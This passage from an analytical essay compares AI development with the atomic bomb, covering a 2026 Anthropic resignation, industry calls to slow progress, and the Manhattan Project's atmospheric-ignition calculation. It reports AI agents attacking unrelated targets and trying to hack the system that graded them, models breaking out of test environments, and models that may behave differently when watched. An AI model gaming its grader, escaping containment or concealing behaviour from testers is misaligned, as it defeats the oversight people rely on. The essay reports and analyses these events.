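In the nuclear half of Gao's comparison, a chain reaction grows if each fission causes more than one further fission on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. A power reactor runs steadily at one, and its operators adjust it with rods that absorb neutrons. In AI, the corresponding number would be how many further improvements of similar size each improvement makes possible. Above one, progress would speed up by itself until something else limited it. Fermi's team could measure their number as they stacked uranium and graphite in Chicago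 in 1942, and knew roughly when the pile would start to sustain itself. AI companies have no agreed way to measure theirs, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The employees were, in effect, asking for ways to measure this process as well as control it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

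Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, writes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but stresses that he did not call it fake. Coxon said his colleagues could see the dangers and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such systems. He was leaving the industry altogether.

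The comparison with Oppenheimer came from a journalist. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a profile on the site ChinaTechNews, opens with Oppenheimer at the Trinity test, and its writer sees the same "collision of authorship and horror" in Coxon. The likeness is slight, since Coxon had not directed anything. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher", according to the profile, and Galloway says he had been at Anthropic for four months.

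Rotblat is a much better match for Coxon. He too was one researcher among many and gave up the work as well as the job. But Rotblat had to leave in silence, whereas Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Five days after the resignation, paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the total at 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement when he left OpenAI in 2024. View counts can overstate the number of people reached, since one person can see a post several times, but the audience was clearly enormous.

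Coxon also gave up money by leaving two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

The reaction inside Anthropic was stranger than the reactions of 1945. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". (paddo's summary says "this decade", which would mean by 2030.) He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

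### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons, neither of which concerned Coxon. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

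In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he believed that even one or two extra years of study could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps.

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
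2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, since some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

The other company heads answered within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at half past twelve, and Hassabis in the evening. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk also repeated his view that AI more capable than people is a greater risk than nuclear weapons.

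The agreement had limits. According to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that each company had the responsibility and the incentive to make its own models safe, and Jensen Huang wanted no new laws. Zuckerberg's chief AI scientist had signed the employees' statement two months earlier, so a senior researcher's signature evidently does not bind his employer. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported careful pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

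Amodei compared his third step to Cold War arms treaties, which came much later than Los Alamos. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his remark that treaties "capping the number of missiles" had limited the possible destruction while leaving each country its deterrent. He thought a limit on how fast AI systems could improve themselves might work the same way, since slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage.

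The treaties are a less comforting precedent than he suggests. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, and then both fitted more warheads to each missile. They had limited only what satellites could count. A speed limit on AI would be even harder to verify, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what the computers inside are doing. Amodei's evaluators could find out if governments let them in, but no foreign inspector had comparable access to missile factories in 1972.

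David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. This test is reasonable but hard to apply. Amodei had already said that companies in democracies could slow down by no more than their lead over China. When a company releases a model later than expected, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was being careful or had technical trouble.

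Some results came quickly. OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators, and Altman said it would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He added that the company need not wait for legislation. The steps that depend on governments have gone much more slowly, and Trump is among those resisting them. In a second essay, Amodei said what he wanted from a federal law, including a speed limit on self-improvement and freedom for states to pass stricter rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of this but objects, as Coxon did, that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and so pushes others to race too.

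### The July meeting and the October letter

AI researchers and nuclear experts have also met in person. On 14 July 2026, Jason Pruet of OpenAI joined a panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems, alongside the physics laureate Andre Geim, the peace laureate Oleksandra Matviichuk and several arms control specialists. The panel also included Tristan Harris, who had asked an audience in 2023 to imagine a telephone call from Oppenheimer. John Mecklin of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moderated.

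These people did not need an analogy, because their subject was the bomb itself. Kimball (2026), another of the panellists, explains his worries in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. In a crisis, software may give commanders a list of responses and leave them little time to think of others. People under stress tend to trust a machine's confident answer over their own judgement. An autonomous weapon might also hit something connected with nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear reply.

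Laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome that month, asking governments and AI developers to prevent the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to commit formally to human control over any launch and to build automatic "firebreaks" into their command systems. He also wants their armed forces to report on how they use AI, with independent audits. Most governments accept the principle that a person must decide, but according to Kimball, the nuclear powers had not held sustained talks on putting it into practice.

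In the October letter on AI systems that escape, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for models able to hack and to record each containment failure, as Constantin reports. The request for a record resembles the 1986 accident conventions more than the monopoly Oppenheimer's group proposed in 1946, and it is the easier of the two requests to grant. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments, but the companies chose what to disclose and when. No government had set up the body by early December.

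### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety released another statement, this time against Anthropic, whose head had signed the center's one-sentence statement in 2023. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February, the month of its quarrel with the Pentagon, to drop its promises to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week.

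Some signatories were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They agreed that Anthropic's conduct did not match its words, but presumably disagreed about what it should do instead. The accusation doesn't depend on any comparison with the bomb. A counterpart in 1945 would be hard to find, because the scientists' employer then, unlike Anthropic, had no reputation for safety to protect and no shares to sell. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, in the largest flotation on record, so the statement seems to have had little effect on investors.

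### Bargaining power in 1945 and 2026

*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a responsibility to use it. The few physicists who understood fission in 1939 had more influence than the people who signed Szilard's petition in July 1945.

Szilard's co-signers worked for one government. They could go back to a university, but nobody else was hiring people to build atomic bombs, and secrecy rules prevented them from telling the public what they objected to. They had also already finished the work. Parts of the Hiroshima bomb had left San Francisco by ship the day before the petition's date. The attack would still have gone ahead if all 70 signatories had resigned on the day of the petition.

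An AI company's work is never finished in this way, because customers leave if it stops improving its models. Researchers who can build the next model therefore have bargaining power. OpenAI's staff showed how much in 2023, when they got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave, though they risked little because Microsoft had offered to hire them.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI weapons. Palantir later took on much of the work, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise. The protest changed what Google did for several years but probably had little effect on what the Pentagon could do.

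Being able to join a rival has a similar effect. It protects the person who objects, but a resignation may then only move a researcher from one company to another. When Leike left OpenAI, he complained that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic, where he signed the employees' statement. Anthropic itself began when a group left OpenAI, which created one more competitor. Coxon's decision to leave the industry is unusual because it took his labour away from all the companies, though he was only one worker among thousands.

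Shares also give employees a financial reason to keep quiet. An employee who leaves loses any options that have not yet vested, and one who already owns shares gains if the company grows quickly. The physicists in Chicago had no such incentive, so although they had less power than AI researchers have now, they also had less to lose by using it.

AI researchers could lose their bargaining power when the models can replace them, as the physicists lost theirs when the bomb was ready. If Amodei is right that AI now does much of the work of improving AI, each successive threat to resign will matter a little less. Researchers who wait to object until the danger is clearer may therefore have less influence.

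A protest's effect has depended little on how many people signed it. The employees' statement had 1,171 signatures and got much less attention than Coxon's seven posts. Coxon had made a personal sacrifice to speak out, which signatories do not usually have to do, and a senior colleague confirmed what he said the next day. His timing was also lucky, because the Hugging Face attack had made runaway AI seem real and Americans were about to vote in congressional elections. Berkowitz thinks a public stand for safety may have been the companies' only way to avoid harsher rules, such as the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders was promoting. It is hard to say how much of the September agreement was due to Coxon, since Amodei might well have published his essay that month anyway.

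The outcome also depended on what the protesters asked for. A company can decide on its own to admit evaluators, and two companies soon promised to do so. Creating an international body requires agreement among governments that distrust one another, and letters have not yet produced one. Szilard's petition asked Truman for a single decision, which should have been the easiest kind of request, but Truman did not see it in time.

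### Leaving and staying

In his essay "Oppenheimer, Inc.", Galloway wrote that the affair was another case of a few people "capturing staggering economic upside while outsourcing the downside" to everyone else. He wants AI regulated, because people who keep the profits and share the risks will accept more risk than the public would. He does not want development to stop, and he gives examples of hospitals where AI saves lives.

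His argument is about founders, but it also applies to their staff. Many researchers say they can do more good inside a company than outside it, and they may be right. Someone who leaves can no longer see the newest models, so within a few months Coxon's knowledge of Anthropic will be out of date. The person who replaces them may also worry less. But researchers with valuable shares would like to believe they do more good by staying, and nobody outside the company can tell whether their reason is sincere or just convenient. Rotblat had the same difficulty judging the colleagues who stayed at Los Alamos.

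Hubinger is the best example in favor of staying. While his employer was preparing to sell shares, he told the public that it had no plan for the problem he works on. This was not in his financial interest, and he could speak with an authority that Coxon lacked. But he still works there, so a listener may reasonably conclude that things cannot be so bad. Stanciuc sees a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved believes in the danger and nobody believes that stopping alone would help. That may accurately describe how they feel, but it repeats the replaceability argument.

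Coxon's resignation probably drew attention to Hubinger's estimate, which few people outside the field would otherwise have noticed. Hubinger, in turn, probably made it harder for Anthropic to dismiss Coxon as a junior employee who had been there for four months. Rotblat and Franck could not have helped each other in this way, because neither was free to speak in public.

Amodei's outside evaluators might make the choice less stark, because they would know what employees know without depending on the company's success. But if a company can choose its evaluators, pay them and end their access at will, they will have some of the same reasons as its staff to stay silent. Amodei gives banking supervisors as a precedent, but they answer to a government, and a bank cannot remove them.

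## What the cases share, and where the comparison holds or fails

These are the answers to the four questions for each of the main cases.

| Speaker | Who has which role | Which years | What lesson | What the speaker then did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Nolan | AI researchers are Oppenheimer | Not specified | People who build and use a technology must answer for it | Turned to AI's effects on film-making |
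| Geoffrey Hinton | Hinton is Oppenheimer, until he drops the quotation | 1942 to 1951, as Oppenheimer recalled them in 1954 | Curiosity comes before caution | Left Google and warned the public |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI is the Manhattan Project | 1942 to 1945 | Work on an enormous scale | Kept building, and backed a slower pace in 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | An interviewer casts him as Oppenheimer | 1946 and 1957 | Create international institutions | Kept building, and proposed a US-led watchdog |
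| Dario Amodei | Chip sellers arm a hostile state, and governments bargain like Cold War powers | The Cold War and after | Deny rivals the chips, then agree on limits | Kept building, and promised to admit outside evaluators |
| Alex Karp | Engineers are the atomic scientists | 1939 to 1945 | Build AI weapons for one's own country | Kept selling software to armed forces |
| US officials | The government and its suppliers are the Manhattan Project | 1942 to 1945 | Win the race | Launched the Genesis Mission |
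| Alexander Schallenberg | Governments are Oppenheimer | Just before the weapon spreads | Make the law first | Left office in 2025, while Austria kept campaigning |
| Employees who signed the July 2026 statement | Two of them compare AI to fission, with nobody as Oppenheimer | 1939 to 1942 | Governments need a way to control the pace | Appealed to the US government |
| Jacob Coxon | A journalist casts him as Oppenheimer, though Rotblat fits better | 1945, or 1944 for Rotblat | Companies should not decide alone | Left the industry |

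Karp and Schallenberg used the same phrase to give opposite advice, mostly because they drew on different years of the bomb's history. Karp relied on the six years from Einstein's letter in 1939 to August 1945, which seem to show that a democracy should build the weapon first. If he had continued to 1949, he would have had to explain why the American lead lasted only four years. Schallenberg wanted the law to come before the weapon, but no government seriously tried to put the bomb under legal control until after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

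Speakers who compare the present to a particular year in the history of the atomic bomb should explain why AI has reached that point, but hardly any do. Choosing one year would be difficult because different kinds of AI are at different stages. Armies already use software to help choose targets, so the comparable moment for that use is after Hiroshima. Nobody has yet built a system far more capable than people at everything, so for that danger the right year may be 1939.

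The speakers' later actions matched their jobs more closely than the lessons they drew from the bomb. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei each drew a different lesson, and all three kept building AI. These prominent cases are not a representative sample, but they give little reason to think that comparing themselves to Oppenheimer changes what people do.

### The researchers Google dismissed

When the film opened in July 2023, *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project* argued that if anybody was Oppenheimer, it was the ethics researchers whom Google had pushed out. None of them appears in the table. Theodore Kim, a computer scientist at Yale, wrote the piece with Shelly Lesher, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse.

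Google's Ethical AI team tried to publish a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. According to Kim and Lesher, the company then fired the team's members over the course of a year, on the pretext that they had not followed its rules for approving papers. They compare this to the 1954 hearing, which emphasized Oppenheimer's delay in reporting a conversation about espionage with his friend Haakon Chevalier. Google, however, said that Timnit Gebru, one of the team's two leaders, had resigned, and that the other, Margaret Mitchell, had broken its security rules.

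The comparison fits the years from 1949 to 1954. In both cases, an insider advised against a bigger version of the technology, and the institution found a procedural reason to remove them. It doesn't fit the earlier years, because the Google researchers had not run the project they criticised. They also continued to be heard afterwards. Gebru founded her own research institute within about a year, and the dispute probably brought the paper many more readers than it would otherwise have had.

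Kim and Lesher compare the heads of AI companies to Edward Teller. Besides promoting the hydrogen bomb, Teller backed Project Plowshare, a scheme to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as blasting a harbour in Alaska and a canal through the Negev desert. The comparison fits the companies' promises better than their warnings, since Teller was not known for publicly warning that his own work might kill everyone.

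A technologist had said that AI differs from the bomb because "nukes don't make stronger nukes". Kim and Lesher reply that they do, since an atomic bomb sets off a hydrogen bomb. Their reply has become less convincing because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of designing their successors, while an atomic bomb cannot design a hydrogen bomb.

Some writers conclude that a sense of duty drove the physicists, while AI is "the Manhattan Project of greed". The financial incentives certainly differ. But Rotblat thought that the most common reason his colleagues stayed at Los Alamos was curiosity, and in 2015 Hinton gave the same reason for his own research. The contrast between duty and greed leaves out curiosity, which may be the motive the two groups share most fully.

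### Where the comparison may hold

In both cases, some of the makers warned of the danger in advance. Franck's committee predicted the arms race, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. But the physicists knew what a working bomb would do, because it was built to kill people. Most of the harm that AI researchers fear would come from a product that didn't do what its makers wanted, or from a customer who misused it. The researchers disagree about how likely either is, so a warning about AI is easier for others to doubt and for the person who gives it to set aside.

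Competition discourages pausing in both cases, and the comparison may understate the problem for AI. AI companies can see and test their rivals' products, whereas after 1944 the Manhattan Project was racing against a German bomb that did not exist. Hatz describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which the most dangerous races are between closely matched competitors. In the model, spending more on safety can raise the total risk, because a developer who feels safer releases a less mature system sooner. Hatz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord uses Soviet spying at Los Alamos to argue against proposals to leave most safety work until powerful AI is nearly ready, when researchers will know what they are dealing with. Ord reasons that the main ideas got out despite wartime secrecy, so the leading AI team would have rivals close behind it and very little time to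 spare.

Most of the scholars in her review nevertheless avoid calling the whole contest an arms race, since AI has many uses besides weapons. One of them, Barnhart, thinks the race to the Moon is a better comparison, because the Americans and Soviets were competing largely for prestige. A race for prestige can be just as hard to stop, but the loser has much less reason to panic.

In both cases, the scientists also lose influence once their employers need them less. The Trinity test marked that point for the physicists, but there may be no equivalent date for AI researchers, who improve a product every few months.

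### Where it may fail

Critics of the comparison usually start with the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. Language models have no comparable separation between peaceful and military uses.

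Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks this makes the nuclear case look too easy. She is a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons arose because governments disagreed about where the line was, and that they settled on lines through long negotiation. She is right about the history, but negotiators could argue about whether uranium enriched to 5 or 20 per cent was acceptable, and an inspector could then check the figure. Nobody has a comparable scale for how dangerous an AI model is.

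Private ownership is another difference, and it affects more than the powers of company heads. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. A government that wants to restrain AI has to start with firms it doesn't own, some of them in other countries. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 offers a partial answer, because it makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. If governments accepted the same rule for AI, they would have a reason to watch their own companies closely.

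The most serious difference is that software is easy to copy. Klyman and Piliero point out that once a company releases a model openly, users can also remove its safeguards cheaply with a little more training. When they wrote, many models just one generation behind the best were already free to download.

The hardware cannot be copied. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States and China hold more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers in June 2025, doubted that hardware gives governments much control for long. One Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips, on machines from one Dutch company, but smugglers have taken large numbers of chips to China, and Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls only delay China's access to advanced chips; the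 American monopoly on the bomb was also temporary.

Finally, AI has caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Klyman and Piliero list the absence of mass deaths among the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and many scholars think the bombing created agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons, while there is no such agreement about AI. But Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the shock persuaded world leaders to stop the bomb's spread. They took more than a decade to create the IAEA. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. If they are right, a disaster alone may not be enough to produce an agreement on AI.

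### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Without a disaster to show how dangerous AI is, people might try to calculate the danger in advance. The Manhattan Project did this once, for the worst outcome its physicists considered, which was that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists at Berkeley, including Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Konopinski suggested there that tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, might help to fuel a fusion bomb. The same line of thought raised the alarming possibility that if an atomic bomb could make hydrogen nuclei fuse, it might do the same to nitrogen, which makes up nearly four-fifths of the air. Each fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread around the world.

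Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago. Compton later called it "the ultimate catastrophe", and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his view that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance.

Bethe soon satisfied himself that it would not happen. The fullest early version of the argument is a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, a year after Trinity, so it may not follow the wartime reasoning exactly. It turns on a single comparison. Very hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse. It loses energy when its electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is so transparent to it. The fire can sustain itself only if the gain is larger than the loss, so the physicists needed one ratio, at every temperature:

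safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

If the ratio is above one, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out.

The physicists calculated the energy loss with a well-tested formula. The energy gain depended on the number of nitrogen nuclei, their speed, the size of the target each presented to the others, and the energy each fusion released. Nobody had measured the target size, so the physicists assumed the worst case, in which any two nuclei that touched at high enough energies would react. They also assumed that every reaction released about as much energy as the most productive kind, and that all of this energy stayed where it was released.

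Even so, the loss was larger than the gain at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain fell as the air grew hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the middle of an atomic bomb. A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, because the fast particles would escape a smaller one before sharing their energy. That would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, whereas about one kilogram split at Trinity. In a ball that large, the electrons would also lose extra energy to light, through a version of the effect that had won Compton his Nobel Prize.

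Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the report left a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. James Conant, the chemist who helped to oversee the project, briefly thought at the Trinity test that the atmosphere had caught fire. Later physicists resolved most of the remaining doubt. In 1979 two of them at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the sea contains.

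### Compton's number

The story usually ends with a probability, but the figure varies ninetyfold across three accounts. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of destroying the world was above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives the limit as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal.

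Kent found no basis for any such number. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. In 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large. Kent still suspects that Compton did say it, because Compton seems never to have corrected Buck.

If so, Compton was willing to accept a considerable risk. Kent judges such figures by multiplying the probability by the number of deaths. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion or so people alive in 1945 equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. Readers of the magazine that printed the interview do not seem to have objected.

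Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI safety and is one of Engels's co-authors, wants AI companies to produce a figure of this kind. He calls it the Compton constant, meaning the probability that people lose control of an extremely capable AI, and has put it at 90 per cent himself. He told The Guardian in May 2025 that companies should have to calculate it because "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He hoped that a figure several companies agreed on would create the political will for international rules.

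That number is not based on anything like the nitrogen calculation. Engels and colleagues had language models play games in which a weaker model tries to supervise a stronger one, and extended the results with a mathematical model. For a particular gap in ability, they estimated that supervision would succeed 52 per cent of the time in one game and 9 per cent in another. Nobody knows which game, if any, resembles the control of a real system, whereas the physicists knew that their calculation had to describe ordinary air.

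People who retell the story tend to miss another advantage the Manhattan Project physicists had. Nobody knew how readily nitrogen nuclei fused, but the size of a nucleus gave a rough upper limit, and the answer was reassuring even at that limit. AI researchers know of no such limit on how capable a system might become or how well it might deceive the people testing it, so their estimates range from no risk to certain disaster depending on what they assume. Unlike nitrogen, AI models may also behave differently when they are being watched.

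An estimate could still be useful if companies had to publish the assumptions behind it, because outsiders could see which ones they disagreed with. Parts of the problem may also be measurable. Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators want the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance because they have records of how often pumps and valves fail. Records of how often AI models break out of test environments would be a start, though even many small escapes would be weak evidence about the chance of a large one, which has never happened.

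A calculation also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, and scientists can be bad at judging that. Kent gives the example of a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. In 1999 physicists who reviewed the danger said that an upper limit on the risk of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, and said that theory alone ruled the disaster out. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone calculated the risk, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part. A company that calculated its own Compton constant would meet neither condition.

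The cases also differ on consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers for permission to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everybody in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The Manhattan Project physicists could not have asked the public for consent without revealing the bomb, but AI companies do not have that excuse for not asking.

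### What scholars make of the analogy

Most academic writing on the subject has little to do with Oppenheimer himself. For her 2025 review, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English that drew on nuclear history to give advice about AI, then followed up their references. She sorted the 43 qualifying works by the problem they addressed.

1. The early control of a new technology, with lessons from Szilard's secrecy campaign and the Baruch Plan.
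2. International security, where scholars adapt ideas such as deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, suggest that rival states might hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects.
3. International institutions and treaties, with the IAEA as the most popular model.
4. Safety rules within one country, with lessons from nuclear power stations.

The last group is the newest and the most hopeful, and its arguments don't require AI to resemble a bomb. Its members want AI developers to prove that a system is safe enough before they run it, as reactor operators must, and to report accidents and near misses. One of them, Trout, looks at nuclear insurance law, which makes a plant's operator pay for an accident, whoever caused it, and often caps the amount.

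Hatz's main argument is that an analogy can be useful because of the differences between the cases. If the IAEA works because uranium is rare and easy to detect, then asking why the same model would fail for AI gives us a checklist of what an AI agency would need.

The argument is good, but it makes the analogy very hard to fault. If both similarities and differences are instructive, no discovery about AI could count against the comparison. Her method also favours the analogy, because she excluded works that discussed it without studying a nuclear case closely and works that made no recommendation. Someone who looked at nuclear history, found nothing useful and wrote about something else would not appear among the 43. The review therefore shows that scholars can use the analogy well, but not whether they would have done better with another.

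Klyman and Piliero think other analogies would often serve better than the nuclear one. They cite Cambridge researchers who have collected 55 analogies for AI, and suggest borrowing from aviation, finance, biological research and the law of the sea. They argue that governments cannot contain AI and so should agree on how to behave with it. One of their favourite examples is a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to keep their warships from manoeuvring dangerously close together and to give notice of hazardous exercises. Governments could give similar notice of AI accidents or very large training runs. A less encouraging example is the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that their countries would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. Within about three years, American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

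Horowitz and Kahn object to the analogy more strongly, arguing that AI is not a weapon at all and that time spent on nuclear-style schemes is taken away from practical work on standards. That tradeoff is real, but their article predates the attack on Hugging Face, which standards for particular industries would not obviously have prevented.

Gibbons, writing after the attack, is harder to classify. The title of her article says that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and she thinks the nuclear analogy has prevailed over at least fifty others. Yet she uses it herself to show how much power individual company heads have, and she wants the US government to gain time to deal with the dangers. She mainly objects to people who take the Manhattan Project as their model.

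In *Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack propose comparing AI to nuclear winter instead of a nuclear explosion. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail even in countries that were not bombed. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think AI does damage in a similar way, through chains of disruption such as disinformation and a loss of shared facts. They warn that thinking only of the explosion encourages the all-or-nothing attitude that made the arms race so dangerous.

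Nuclear winter has an advantage over both Hiroshima and Hinton's Chernobyl as a comparison, since it allows for harm that builds up slowly and far from its source. But a nuclear winter still begins with a war, which a government can choose not to start. The erosion that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe has no such beginning. Their model also fits false news better than it fits agents that hack a power grid in an afternoon. A single nuclear event seems unlikely to be a good comparison for every danger from AI.

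### An atomic agency for AI

The most common proposal is an AI counterpart to the IAEA. Altman recommended it to the US Senate in May 2023, António Guterres has suggested something similar, and Hassabis mentioned it in Paris. Its supporters want a body that would set safety standards, do technical research, inspect the most powerful projects and help poorer countries share the benefits.

The International Atomic Energy Agency had mixed purposes from the start. President Eisenhower proposed it in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Röhrlich explains that Eisenhower wanted to limit the spread of the bomb, but also to make nuclear technology respectable and draw attention away from its military side. The agency opened in 1957 and has both promoted the technology and policed it. An AI company might welcome a similar agency because it would make AI respectable. Kim and Lesher suspect that this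 was OpenAI's aim, and that an agency would protect the largest companies as the nuclear rules protected the countries that already had bombs.

The IAEA's inspectors mainly compare a country's records with the material in its plants, and treat eight kilograms of missing plutonium as enough for a bomb. That threshold stays much the same because the physics doesn't change. Inspectors of AI could count chips in data centres, and Baker, one of the scholars in Hatz's review, thinks this would make checking about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. But programmers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so a limit that was safe one year might be too high the next. Inspectors could also do nothing about models that people had already downloaded.

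A more serious problem, which supporters rarely mention, is that the IAEA's strictest duties fall on countries without nuclear weapons. It has never had the power to inspect the American or Soviet arsenals. The most capable AI comes from the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to start with the kind of country that the IAEA has mostly left alone. Enforcement would also be difficult. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later, and the agency could only report it to the Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto.

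Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on existing bodies, such as the organisations that set international rules for aviation and telecommunications. That makes sense for AI in aircraft or telephone networks, but it leaves out general systems that belong to no single industry, which pose the worst dangers. A modest agency could fill part of this gap by collecting accident reports and visiting the largest data centres. It would not stop a government determined to race, but it could alert other governments sooner. Such information would have been welcome to the Allies in 1944.

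In the October 2026 podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that countries should learn to govern AI at home before they aim for international frameworks. The IAEA's methods support this argument. Its inspectors check the records each government keeps on its nuclear plants, and they could do little in a country that kept none. The United States still has no federal law that would let its own officials inspect a frontier AI company in this way, so for now an international inspector would have very little to check.
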